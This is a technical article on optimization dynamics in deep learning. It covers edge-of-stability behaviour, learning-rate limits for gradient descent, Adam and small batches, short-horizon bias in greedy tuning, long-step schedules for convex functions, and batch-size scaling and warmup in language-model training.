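The loss L = ½(xy − 1)² is simple enough to follow by hand. It is zero wherever xy = 1, so its minima form a curve. The sharpness along that curve is x² + y², whose lowest value is 2, where x = y.

Gradient descent starts at (2.2, 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.5. The loss there is only 0.005, but the sharpness is about 5.1, above the threshold of 2/η = 4. Each step subtracts 0.5(xy − 1)y from x and 0.5(xy − 1)x from y. The last column below gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient descent would reach from each point if it switched to extremely small steps.

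| Step | x | y | Loss | Sharpness of that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.025 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.008 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.0004 | 2.9 |

For seven steps, the run looks like ordinary divergence. The parameters jump from one side of the valley to the other and the loss grows almost ninetyfold, but the loss then falls to zero.

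Each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². Extremely small steps would leave x² − y² unchanged and end at a minimum with sharpness √((x² − y²)² + 4). Large swings lead to a flatter minimum because they shrink x² − y², whichever side of the valley they land on. The first step shrinks x² − y² by 0.25% and the eighth by 22%.

In the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, training kept pushing the sharpness back up, so it hovered around the threshold. Nothing pushes it back up here, so the run recovers once and the sharpness then stays well below the threshold.

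### Predicting the average path

The exact oscillations are hard to predict, particularly when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predicted the smoothed path of the parameters instead. Averaged over many swings, the displacement d is zero, so the term that causes the oscillation drops out. The average of d², written σ², is not zero, and the average path follows

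dθ/dt = −η(G + ½σ²∇S).

This is ordinary downhill motion with a penalty on sharpness. The value of σ² follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only an oscillation with σ² = 2α/β exactly cancels progressive sharpening. In the earlier numerical example, the typical displacement is then 0.01, and the oscillation adds about 0.01 to the loss.

One test of the predictions used a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction became unstable at around step 3,600. The predicted path stayed close to the real one, and the predicted σ² matched the size of the oscillations. A path calculated without the sharpness penalty drifted away from the real one.

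The smoothed path also explains how training can progress while the loss goes up and down. The measured loss is roughly the loss on the smoothed path plus a contribution from the oscillation. The loss on the smoothed path falls steadily, so a spike in the measured loss doesn't necessarily mean that training has lost progress.

The derivation is informal, covers only full-batch training, and assumes that the sharpness returns to 2/η. It can therefore be used to describe a run that stabilizes itself, but not to determine which learning rate would be too high for that to happen.

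### Adam

Adam's divisors change the curvature that matters for stability. If the divisors stay fixed, Adam behaves like gradient descent on a rescaled loss in which each parameter's curvature is divided by its divisor. For example, curvatures of 10 and 1 with divisors of 5 and 1 become 2 and 1, so without momentum the learning-rate limit rises from 0.2 to 1.

Momentum raises the limit further. Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, so with β₁ = 0.9 the limit is 38 divided by the largest rescaled curvature, compared with 3.8 for ordinary momentum. Computing 2/λ_max from a language model's raw Hessian gives a number with little connection to the learning rates at which Adam becomes unstable. Even the correct limit changes during training, because Adam's divisors and the curvature both change.

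### Small batches

With small batches, the curvature itself is noisy, because each batch has its own Hessian. Suppose a loss has one parameter, and the curvature of single examples has mean h and variance v. A step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η times the batch's curvature. The average squared distance shrinks only if

η < (2/h) / (1 + v/(h²B)).

Like the one-step optimum, this limit is proportional to the batch size B for small batches and levels off for large ones, here at 2/h. If 1% of examples have a curvature of 100 and the rest have zero curvature, the limit is 0.02 for a batch of one, about 1 for a batch of 100, and 2 for the exact gradient.

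Even this limit isn't strict. Meterez and colleagues give the example of two equally likely losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ². With a batch size of one and η = 1, each step multiplies θ by 0 or −2. The average of θ² doubles at every step because a few runs grow enormously. Yet in almost every run, θ is eventually multiplied by 0 and lands exactly on the minimum.

Two recent studies tested how close real language-model training is to the stability limit. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, froze Adam's divisors and continued training at a range of learning rates to find the lowest rate at which the parameters diverged.

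They first had to correct for negative curvature. On a quadratic that curves downward in even one direction, gradient descent diverges at every positive learning rate. Every model they studied had some negative curvature, usually less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature, yet real training remained stable. They therefore added just enough curvature in all directions to cancel the negative curvature.

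After the correction, the critical rate was often close to the rate in use. In one case, training on the quadratic was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Real training remained stable. The critical rate was well above the rate in use when the learning rate had decayed far enough or the batch was small. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared was larger where the critical batch size was larger. Critical batch size here means the largest batch whose final loss was within 0.3% of the best.

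Meterez and colleagues reach a different conclusion about small batches. They varied the learning rate and the batch size together, by factors of up to four in each direction, for models trained with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. All three models were usually within a factor of two of instability, and halving the learning rate always made the quadratic stable. For batches of 1 and 64, stability depended mainly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as the formula above predicts for small batches. For batches of 1,024, the limit hardly depended on the batch size.

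Meterez and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the tests. Cai and colleagues ran theirs for at most 50 steps, which with small batches covers too few tokens for a slow instability to show. This is plausible, but the two teams also used different quadratics. Meterez and colleagues had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise a single spike made nearly every setting diverge. They link these spikes to rare tokens and rarely active neurons. When a token has not appeared for a long time, Adam's divisor for its parameters shrinks to almost zero, so the token's next appearance causes a huge step. In real training the divisor would quickly grow again, but in the test it was frozen.

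Both studies find that large-batch training commonly runs near the stability limit without failing. For small batches, 2/λ_max is the wrong limit whichever study is right, because it ignores differences between batches.

### Do higher-order terms affect speed?

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, report results that seem to make higher-order terms less important. They trained language models of 45 and 150 million parameters with the full Gauss-Newton method. At each step, this method treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters, replaces the loss with a quadratic, and moves toward the quadratic's minimum. With very large batches, it reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, compared with 78 for a version that ignored interactions between layers and 292 for SOAP.

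Abreu and colleagues concluded that higher-order terms of the loss "may not be critical for convergence speed". Their result is good evidence that a quadratic can give an excellent direction for a large step. The method follows the quadratic closely and was more than five times as fast, counted in steps, which would be unlikely if third-order terms made the quadratic badly wrong over that distance.

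This result is much weaker evidence that a quadratic can supply the learning rate. The method builds a new quadratic after every step, so it accounts for changes in curvature between steps. It also chose how far to move by testing the true loss, which contains all the higher-order terms, along the proposed direction. The researchers found this line search essential for stable training.

The experiments also skipped the start of training. Every run began from a model that AdamW had already trained on 5% of the usual number of tokens. The quadratic approximations of Meterez and colleagues were least accurate in that early phase, where they suspect higher-order terms matter most.

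For simpler optimizers, higher-order terms probably do affect speed, though indirectly. Plain gradient descent needs large learning rates to make progress in flat directions, and it can use them only because oscillation limits the sharpness. In the small network that Cohen and colleagues trained, avoiding the edge of stability nearly quadrupled the number of steps. Gauss-Newton depends less on this effect because it accounts for differences in curvature between directions.

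### Where training does diverge

Self-stabilization can fail. In the two-parameter example, doubling the learning rate to 1 while keeping the same starting point raises the loss from 0.005 to more than 2,000 in five steps. The swings grow so fast that the parameters leave the valley before the sharpness has fallen enough.

*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) studies this upper limit for networks whose learning rate is too high from the beginning. It divides learning rates into three ranges according to λ₀, the sharpness at the start of training. Below 2/λ₀, training proceeds as the quadratic approximation predicts. Above 2/λ₀, the loss rises, then the parameters move to a flatter region and training converges, which the paper calls the catapult effect. At still higher rates, training diverges. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the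 paper conjectures a maximum learning rate of about 12/λ₀, six times the stability limit, and confirms this in many cases.

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes how the catapult depends on a network's width, n. The network's outputs must grow to about √n before the curvature starts to fall substantially and training can recover, so they grow larger in wider networks. This growth takes a number of steps proportional to log n.

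The 12/λ₀ rule is a useful reminder that the stability limit can be far too cautious, but relying on the rule for a language model would be risky. It comes from simpler training setups, and it uses only the sharpness at the start of training, so it can't account for instability that develops later.

Large sweeps suggest that late instability is a problem. In a study by Aach and colleagues, 9 of the 75 diffusion-model runs failed about halfway through training, mostly at the larger learning rates, so a short trial would have missed these failures. About 6% of the language-model runs also diverged after spikes in the loss, all at the two highest learning rates in the search. Aach and colleagues kept the failed runs in their dataset because they show where the usable range of batch sizes and learning rates ends.

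A learning rate can also be too high without causing a visible collapse. When Cai and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate on the quadratic averaged about a tenth of the rate in use. Training continued but ended with a higher loss. The best learning rate may therefore be well below the rate at which training fails, and completing a run without failure isn't evidence that its rate is good.

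### A loss that really is quadratic

Linear regression has an exactly quadratic loss, so oscillation can't lower its sharpness. It is the case where the stability limit should come closest to being a wall. Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, analysed SGD on such a problem, with each example providing information about only one direction. Their stability condition is

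η < 2B / (tr(H) + λ_max(B − 1)).

The stability limit on the learning rate is 2/tr(H) for a batch of one and approaches 2/λ_max for very large batches. For a fixed total number of examples, the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size B. The researchers estimate the critical batch size as the value of B at which the best learning rate reaches the stability limit. In part of the range they studied, this estimate grows with the amount of data at the same rate as in the linear-regression theory of Zhang and colleagues.

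One test of the estimate used a learning rate that fell linearly to zero and a budget of 200,000 examples. The final error hardly changed until the batch size approached the estimate, which was between about 1,000 and 2,700 examples depending on how unevenly the curvature was spread. Beyond the estimate, the error grew explosively. A second test measured the number of steps needed to reach a fixed target error. Each doubling of the batch size roughly halved that number until the batch was a few times the theoretical limit. After that, larger batches needed more steps.

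The falling learning rate may explain why the savings continued past the limit. The stability condition assumes a constant rate, but a rate that starts above the limit and falls to zero exceeds it only for the first part of the run. In a single direction without noise, a long run can start at up to about 2.3 times the limit and still finish closer to the minimum than it began, because the later steps shrink the error by more than the early ones enlarged it.

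## Why the best next step is not the best policy

The one-step theory assumes that each update should lower the loss as much as possible. A line search can pursue that goal without a formula for the learning rate, by testing several step lengths at every update and keeping the best. In practice, training this way makes rapid progress for a few steps and then almost stops, so the theory assumes the wrong goal.

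### Half the step in use

In an appendix, McCandlish and colleagues describe nearly deterministic training, with a line search along the true gradient at every step. The first few steps lower the loss significantly, but later steps shrink quickly and achieve little.

They also trained models at a fixed learning rate and used line searches only to measure what length of each update would have reduced the loss most. That length settled at almost exactly half the actual one. This happened with an LSTM trained with Adam and an image classifier trained with SGD, at learning rates spanning several orders of magnitude, while both models were still learning.

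If the gradient lies along the sharpest direction, the quadratic approximation predicts that the learning rate at the edge of stability is twice the one-step optimum. The curvature along the gradient is then λ_max, so the one-step optimum is 1/λ_max and the stability limit is 2/λ_max. A step at the limit crosses the valley to a point of equal height on the other side, and the lowest point is halfway. McCandlish and colleagues favoured this explanation, and they measured rapid, long-lived oscillations in the gradient.

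The gradient has to align closely with the sharp direction for the actual step to be much longer than the best one. If the sharpness is 200, the curvature in all other directions is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the actual step is 1.8 times as long as the best one when 90% of the gradient's squared length lies in the sharp direction. At 50%, the two steps are about equal.

Gradient noise can produce the same factor of two well below the stability limit, which may explain why it appeared at such different learning rates. In the one-parameter bowl with curvature h, SGD settles at an average squared distance of ησ²/(hB(2 − ηh)) from the minimum. Putting the corresponding slope into the formula for η_opt gives exactly η/2 for every stable η. This is because a step of size η leaves the loss unchanged on average once it has settled. The expected loss after a step is a parabola in the step size,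 so if it is equal at 0 and η, its minimum is at η/2. The factor should therefore appear whenever the downhill and curvature terms nearly cancel, so that the net progress per step is small compared with either term.

The measured one-step optimum mostly reflects the learning rate already in use. If someone halves the rate to match that optimum, the optimum will soon halve too. A line search makes this correction at every step, which is why its steps keep shrinking.

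### What noise hides

Shrinking the learning rate lowers the loss mainly by reducing fluctuations in the sharp directions. Suppose a loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, and the batch gradient has a noise variance of 100 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. At a learning rate of 0.01, fluctuations in the sharp direction have settled and contribute 0.5 to the loss on average. The parameters are still a distance of 1 from the minimum along the flat direction, which adds another 0.5.

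The best next step has a learning rate of about 0.005 and lowers the expected loss by 0.255. Staying at 0.01 lowers it by only 0.01 but moves the parameters twice as far along the flat direction. Choosing the best next step each time for 500 steps reduces the learning rate to about 0.00016 and the loss to about 0.4, with nearly all of the remaining loss in the flat direction. Keeping the rate at 0.01 for 450 steps and then decaying it over the last 50 reduces the loss to about 0.012.

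Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named this effect short-horizon bias. They studied a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions over 250 steps and compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum:

| Choice of learning rate and momentum | Final expected loss |
|---|---|
| Best for the next step, chosen anew each time | 63.86 |
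| Best fixed values | 42.19 |
| Schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 | 4.25 |

The greedy choice did worse than never adjusting the settings. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before decaying it. During those steps, the loss in the sharpest directions hardly fell.

In this model, the bias arises only when gradients are noisy and curvature is uneven. With exact gradients, choosing both the learning rate and the momentum greedily is optimal. With equal curvature and equal noise in all directions, the greedy learning rate is optimal for SGD without momentum. Wu and colleagues therefore suggested that large batches or good preconditioners might make short-sighted tuning work.

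They also tested the effect on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They fitted the starting learning rate and its speed of decay to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The schedule fitted to 100 steps decayed much faster, and at step 20,000 its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000 steps. Looking 100 steps ahead is much better than looking one step ahead, but it was still far too short here. Brief trial runs can therefore be misleading when choosing a learning rate.

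### Winning every step and losing the run

Very large batches remove most of the noise, so greedy tuning might work there. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) tested this without batch noise by using every example at each step. The experiments trained several image classifiers and a small character-level language model on sets of 1,024 to 4,096 examples, and compared a tuned constant learning rate with two automatic tuners. One was a line search that accepted any step that reduced the loss sufficiently. The other set the learning rate to the minimum of the quadratic approximation along the update, which for gradient descent is η_max.

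The constant rate did better in the long run with both gradient descent and RMSProp, although the line search was sometimes ahead early on. In one gradient-descent experiment, the tuners' learning rates fell by three orders of magnitude as the sharpness rose, and the product of learning rate and sharpness stayed just below the stability threshold of 2.

The tuners fail because they suppress the oscillations that normally limit sharpness. If a tuner holds the learning rate at 1.9/λ_max, each swing is 10% smaller than the last, and after 50 steps the swings are about 0.5% of their original size. Nothing then stops the sharpness from rising. As it rises, the tuner has to lower the learning rate to keep it at 1.9/λ_max, and the sharpness rises again.

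Roulet and colleagues then doubled the greedy learning rate. Under the quadratic approximation, a step of that length makes no progress. Yet this rule always beat the greedy one, and it generally matched or beat the tuned constant rate. A multiplier of 2.0625 did better than doubling in all but one case, while 2.5 usually led to divergence.

In a separate comparison on small subsets of CIFAR-100, the greedy step consistently lowered the loss more than the other step when both started from the same points during training, but the run that used the greedy step finished with a higher loss. The tuner achieved the immediate reductions it was designed for, so this is direct evidence against judging a learning rate by its immediate effect.

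The advantage of doubling mostly disappeared with small batches. The best multiplier fell as batches got smaller, and at some sizes the greedy rule performed best. A line search on a single batch tends to choose a longer step than one on the full loss, which can offset its usual bias toward short steps. This offset isn't reliable, though. When Wu and colleagues looked five steps ahead using one repeated batch, the learning rate became so large that training was unstable. Fixed schedules could also outperform the doubled rule, even with exact gradients.

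### Long steps on convex functions

Choosing the learning rate that lowers the loss most at each step can be a poor policy even when the gradient is exact and the curvature never changes. For example, a quadratic bowl with curvatures of 10 and 1 has a loss of 0.55 at distances of 0.1 and 1 from the minimum along those two directions. From there, the best first step for plain gradient descent has a learning rate of 0.18 and lowers the loss to 0.37. A second step chosen the same way lowers it to 0.25. A first step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss only to 0.405, but it removes all the error in the sharp direction. A second step with a learning rate of 1, five times the stability limit, then lands exactly on the minimum.

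Mathematicians have known since 1953 how to choose such sequences for quadratics. They were much less sure whether varying the learning rate could help on convex functions in general, which never curve downward but can curve more in some places than others. The best rates for quadratics can make gradient descent diverge on these functions.

Suppose the curvature never exceeds ℓ, so the descent lemma guarantees progress at any learning rate below 2/ℓ. With a constant rate of 1/ℓ, the error after n steps (the loss minus its minimum) is at most ℓD²/(4n + 2), where D is the distance from the start to the minimum. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2026) explains why rates of at most 2/ℓ can't do much better. On a function with a long, gentle slope, they leave the error above a constant divided by n. But if every rate exceeds 2/ℓ, the parameters move ever further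 from the minimum of a bowl with curvature ℓ. Any faster guarantee therefore needs a mixture of low and high rates.

In *Stepsize Hedging*, Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) compare varying the learning rate to hedging a bet. Short steps are bad on flat functions and long steps are bad on steep ones, but a single convex function can't be the worst case for both. For functions with curvatures between 1 and 4, the best constant learning rate is 0.4, which guarantees that each step shrinks the distance to the minimum to at most 0.6 of its previous value. Alternating between 1/3 and 1/2 guarantees an average factor of 0.577 per step. After 100 steps, the guaranteed distance is about 47 times smaller than with the constant rate.

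*Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps* (Grimmer, 2023) uses computer-assisted proofs to study steps longer than 2/ℓ. Alternating between 2.9/ℓ and 1.5/ℓ gives an error bound of about ℓD²/(2.2n), and a repeating pattern of 127 steps, one of them 370/ℓ, gives ℓD²/(5.83n). The loss can rise within a pattern but is lower by the end of it. Both results improve on the textbook bound of ℓD²/(2n). They don't prove that long steps beat the best constant rate, because sharper analyses give a bound of about ℓD²/(4n) at 1/ℓ and as little as half that for constant rates between 1/ℓ and 2/ℓ.

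Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II*, removed this doubt by improving the power of n. In their silver schedule, the learning rate at step t is

η_t = (1 + ρ^(ν(t) − 1)) / ℓ,

where ρ = 1 + √2 is the silver ratio and ν(t) is the number of times that 2 divides t. In units of 1/ℓ, the first eight rates are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41 and 6.83. One step in four exceeds 2/ℓ, and step 32 is about 35/ℓ. When n is one less than a power of two, the error is at most

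ℓD² / (2n^1.2716).

The guaranteed error is about 3.3 times smaller than with a constant rate of 1/ℓ after 1,023 steps, and about 22 times smaller after about a million. *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps* (Grimmer, Shu and Wang, 2023) independently proved a rate of n^(−1.0564) with a different sequence of increasingly long steps.

*Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) proves that no learning-rate schedule fixed in advance can improve on the silver rate by more than a constant factor. Nesterov's 1983 method beats that limit by using momentum, achieving a rate of n^(−2).

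The best schedule also depends on when training will stop. The silver guarantee applies at particular step counts, and the error can be much higher just after a long step. If one schedule has to give a good result whenever training stops, the best possible exponent falls from about 1.27 to 1.12. Ye and Liu proved this limit, which matches the exponent an existing schedule achieves.

These results don't carry over directly to language models, because the proofs require a convex loss and exact gradients, and a step of 35/ℓ would greatly amplify any gradient noise. The proofs do show that a sequence of individually safe steps is not always the best policy, even on well-behaved functions.

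### Theory for whole runs

A theory can avoid short-horizon bias by predicting the loss at the end of a run from all of its learning rates together. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) argues that convex theory of this kind agrees well with the schedules that work for large models. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, build on that work and add batch size. For a run of T steps whose learning rate ends at zero, their formula for the final loss is

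L_T ≈ L₀ + D²/(2 Σ η_t) + ½ Σ η_t² (a + v/B_t) / R_t,

where L₀ is the lowest possible loss, R_t is the sum of the learning rates still to come after step t, and a + v/B_t bounds the average squared length of the batch gradient.

The D² term is large if the learning rates are too small to cover the distance to the minimum. The last term is the penalty for each step's error, divided by the amount of movement still to come. An early error therefore matters little because later steps can correct it, while the same error near the end remains. This favours a high learning rate for much of the run and a decay at the end, like the optimized schedule in the noisy quadratic.

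With a constant batch size, the formula can be worked out by hand. Let Q = a + v/B. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the best peak rate is D/√(QT), and the excess loss is 2D/√(T/Q). For a constant rate over 100,000 steps, the corresponding bound, which includes the error of the final step, gives a best rate about 3.6 times lower and an excess loss about 80% higher. The best peak rate therefore depends on the shape of the rest of the schedule, which a single-step calculation cannot take into account. It also halves when the run is four times longer.

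Li and colleagues fitted the formula to loss curves from a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with a variant of Muon. After an early transient, the formula followed the curves closely for many schedules of learning rate and batch size, and the results with AdamW were similar. The close fit is surprising because the bound was derived for SGD on convex functions. But the researchers fitted L₀, D, a and v to the same curves, so the fit is better evidence for the equation's form than for its ability to predict a new run.

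A stronger test is whether the formula improves training. Li and colleagues used it to derive how the batch size should change during a run, and they report that the resulting schedules improved compute efficiency by 6% to 15%. They also compared runs with the same number of tokens and the same ratio of learning rate to batch size at every point. Lowering the learning rate gave a final loss 0.017 to 0.743 lower than raising the batch size did. The formula accounts for this through *a*, the part of the squared gradient that a larger batch doesn't reduce.

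The formula is more useful for choosing the shape of a schedule than for setting its peak. Nobody knows D or Q before training, so the first good peak rate still has to come from a search. The formula can then help adjust that rate for a longer run. The formula also has no curvature term, so it can't predict whether a proposed rate will make training diverge.

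## How the estimates are used in a training run

Practitioners use the theory to make first guesses. They use a scaling rule to estimate a learning rate for a new batch size, and a measured critical batch size to estimate how large the batch can usefully be. They then adjust both based on trial runs. Sometimes the adjustment is a few percent, and sometimes the trial runs work better without the scaling rule.

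### Centring the search

McCandlish and colleagues first tried a coarse grid of batch sizes and learning rates for each task to find reasonable bounds. They then centred their searches on the learning rate given by the saturating formula, η_∞/(1 + B_turn/B)^α.

The formula has only a few constants, so using it reduces the number of runs needed to find the best learning rate. Suppose that rate varies a hundredfold across eight batch sizes. Covering the whole range in factors of two takes eight runs per batch size, or 64 in all. If the formula is accurate to within a factor of two, three runs per batch size, or 24 in all, are enough. If the error is larger, the best value tested will usually be at the edge of the grid, and the search will need a few more runs.

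They also suggested a shortcut, which they had not investigated thoroughly. Because well-tuned runs have the same noise scale at the same loss, someone could measure it in one such run with a small batch, then adjust the learning rate at a larger batch until the noise scale matches. The shortcut looks doubtful for Adam. In the transformer that Gray and colleagues tested, the noise scale didn't change with the batch size, so the shortcut would have left the learning rate unchanged.

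### From 1 million to 4 million tokens

Suppose a team has found that 3 × 10⁻⁴ is the best peak learning rate for batches of 1 million tokens, and wants to move to batches of 4 million. The rules disagree by up to a factor of four:

| Rule | Multiplier | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Saturating, B_turn = 4 million, α = ½ | √(5/2) ≈ 1.58 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Square root | 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
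| Linear | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

The saturating multiplier is √(5/2) because 1 + B_turn/B falls from 5 to 2. The turnover of 4 million tokens is an estimate. A turnover of 1 million would give a learning rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, and one of 16 million would give 5.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Five trial runs can test all these values, at 3, 4.2, 6, 8.5 and 12 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose their final losses are 2.462, 2.451, 2.447, 2.450 and 2.460. A parabola through the three lowest losses, plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate, has its minimum at about 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. The linear rule would raise the loss by about 0.013 and the old rate would raise it by 0.015, while the saturating rule would raise it by only 0.002. If runs with different random seeds also differ by about 0.002, the sweep rules out the linear rule and the old rate. It can't distinguish between the other two rules, but choosing between them makes little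 difference to the loss.

Each trial in a learning-rate sweep should lower its rate to near zero before the losses are compared. Otherwise the comparison will be biased towards low rates, because they leave smaller fluctuations in the loss.

*ScheduleFree+* (2026), which develops an optimizer that needs no learning-rate schedule, followed a similar procedure for language models. It tuned the learning rate at a batch size of 1 million tokens and used the square-root rule to set the rate for other batch sizes. In a direct test, the square-root rule worked better than linear scaling. At the smallest batch size, though, tuning by hand gave a lower loss than the rule.

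Most teams can't afford five full runs of a large model, so they tune on small or short runs and extrapolate. Li and colleagues, whose convex-theory formula predicts the final loss from the whole schedule, divide the peak rate by the square root of the factor by which the number of steps grows. A rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ tuned over 2,500 steps would become 6 × 10⁻⁵ over 250,000. In the MuonH experiments, the rate fell more slowly, in inverse proportion to the 0.32 power of the amount of training data, which would give about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A trial of intermediate length would help decide between the two.

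### A correction at the Allen Institute for AI

Tao and colleagues used the square-root rule in a much larger run and found a small, visible error. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 23.1 billion parameters, 3.21 billion of them active for each token, on about 2.07 trillion tokens. They increased the batch size in six steps, from about 1 million tokens to about 25 million, and at each step raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

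At the later jumps in batch size, at about 409 billion, 777 billion and 1.375 trillion tokens, the smoothed loss curve bent downward. A learning rate slightly too low for the new batch size also produces this bend, so the bend is not clear evidence that training has improved. The lower rate shrinks the fluctuations, so the loss falls sooner, but the parameters move more slowly in the flat directions.

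In further tuning runs, an exponent of 0.53 removed the bend more consistently than 0.5. The larger exponent raises the learning rate by an extra 2.1% at each doubling of the batch, and by about 10% over the whole 24-fold increase. In the example above, it would give 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁴, a difference too small to detect in the sweep.

The evidence for the exponent 0.53 is limited. Tao and colleagues did not plot the tuning runs, and they judged the exponent by how smoothly the loss continued, not by the final loss. They present it as their own recipe, not a universal exponent. They also doubt that Adam's slow response to a change in noise fully explains the bend. With their β₂ of 0.95, Adam's average of squared gradients covers about 20 steps, but the bend lasted for thousands.

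The correction illustrates their view that critical batch size can indicate when to enlarge the batch, but not which learning rate to use.

In another experiment, adjusting the learning rate according to a plausible calculation led to a slightly higher loss than leaving it alone. If each token in a mixture-of-experts model uses 4 of 64 experts, an expert learns from a sixteenth of the batch, so by analogy with the square-root rule, its learning rate should be a quarter of the rate for the rest of the model. Tao and colleagues trained models with 2.51 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, sweeping nine learning rates with and without this adjustment. The best loss was 2.873 without it and 2.878 with it.

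The best main learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁴ without the adjustment and 2 × 10⁻³ with it. The latter gave the experts a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so retuning undid much of the reduction in their rate. Each setting was run only once, so the 0.005 difference is weak evidence that the adjustment does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

### Batch-size warmup

The critical batch size grows during training, so a fixed batch size is a compromise between wasting tokens early in the run, when the batch is too large, and taking unnecessary steps later, when it is too small. Batch-size warmup instead starts with a small batch and enlarges it as the critical batch size grows.

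Merrill and colleagues double the batch size and multiply the learning rate by √2 when the critical batch size reaches twice the current batch size. They tested this rule on OLMo 1B, starting with a batch of 1,024 documents, or about 4.2 million tokens. Based on their branching measurements, they chose to double the batch at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. They saw little value in following the critical batch size more closely.

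This schedule was compared with fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. Each run trained on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. The step counts below are calculated from the batch sizes and token counts.

| Schedule | Steps | Loss before decay | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch (1,024) | 157,000 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| Warmup (1,024 to 4,096) | 89,000 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
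| Large batch (4,096) | 39,000 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The warmup run took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and reached a slightly lower loss. The large-batch run took 75% fewer steps but had the highest final loss of the three. Before the learning rate decayed, its loss had been lower than the small-batch run's. The order reversed once the decay had removed most of the noise, so comparisons made before the decay can mislead.

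Results on other measures were mixed. After the decay, warmup had the lowest loss on C4, a collection of web text, but the small batch did better on the Pile, another text collection. The small batch was also best at predicting the correct answers to standard test questions, with 0.9999 bits per byte compared with 1.0076 for warmup and 1.0193 for the large batch (lower is better).

The loss differences are small, and they are easier to judge when converted into data. Under the loss law that Schaipp quotes, the large-batch run would need about 6% more tokens to match the small-batch run and about 23% more to match the warmup run. Even with 23% more tokens, it would take only about 48,000 steps, a little over half as many as the warmup run. These figures are rough because the law comes from other models. They suggest that warmup is the better choice when computation is scarce, and that a large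 fixed batch is better when time is scarce.

The comparison also lacks a run with a fixed batch of 2,048 documents, which would have taken about 78,000 steps, fewer than warmup did. The experiment therefore shows that warmup can save many steps without raising the training loss, but not that it beats the best fixed batch.

### How fast should the batch grow?

McCandlish and colleagues had already derived a batch-size schedule in 2018. Saving one step by enlarging the batch takes about B²/B_noise extra tokens, where B is the batch size and B_noise is the noise scale. If this number is higher in one part of training than in another, moving tokens from the first part to the second reduces the total number of steps without using more tokens. The best schedule therefore keeps the number constant, so the batch size grows as the square root of the noise scale.

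In the earlier example with a changing noise scale, it was 200,000 tokens for the first 5,000 exact steps and 1.8 million for the other 5,000. These schedules would reach the same loss:

| Schedule | Batch in each part (tokens) | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 million throughout | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| Equal to the noise scale | 200,000, then 1.8 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| Square root of the noise scale | 447,000, then 1.34 million | 18,900 | 18.9 billion |

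Even when the noise scale changes ninefold, the best batch-size schedule saves only about 5%. Keeping the batch equal to the noise scale, which is close to what batch-size warmup aims for, saves nothing compared with the fixed batch.

For the classifier of photographed house numbers, the same theory predicted about 4% fewer steps above the minimum for a given number of examples. Some of the measured gains looked too large for this effect to explain, particularly with large batches. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that the schedule may also have helped by warming up the learning rate, since they tied the learning rate to the batch size and started with a small batch.

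Li and colleagues give a different reason to enlarge the batch. In their formula for the final loss, late errors cost more than early ones, even if the gradient noise stays constant. For a fixed budget of tokens and steps, the best batch size at step t is proportional to

η_t / √R_t,

where R_t is again the sum of the learning rates still to come. The peak learning rate affects every step equally, so it has no effect on the shape of the schedule.

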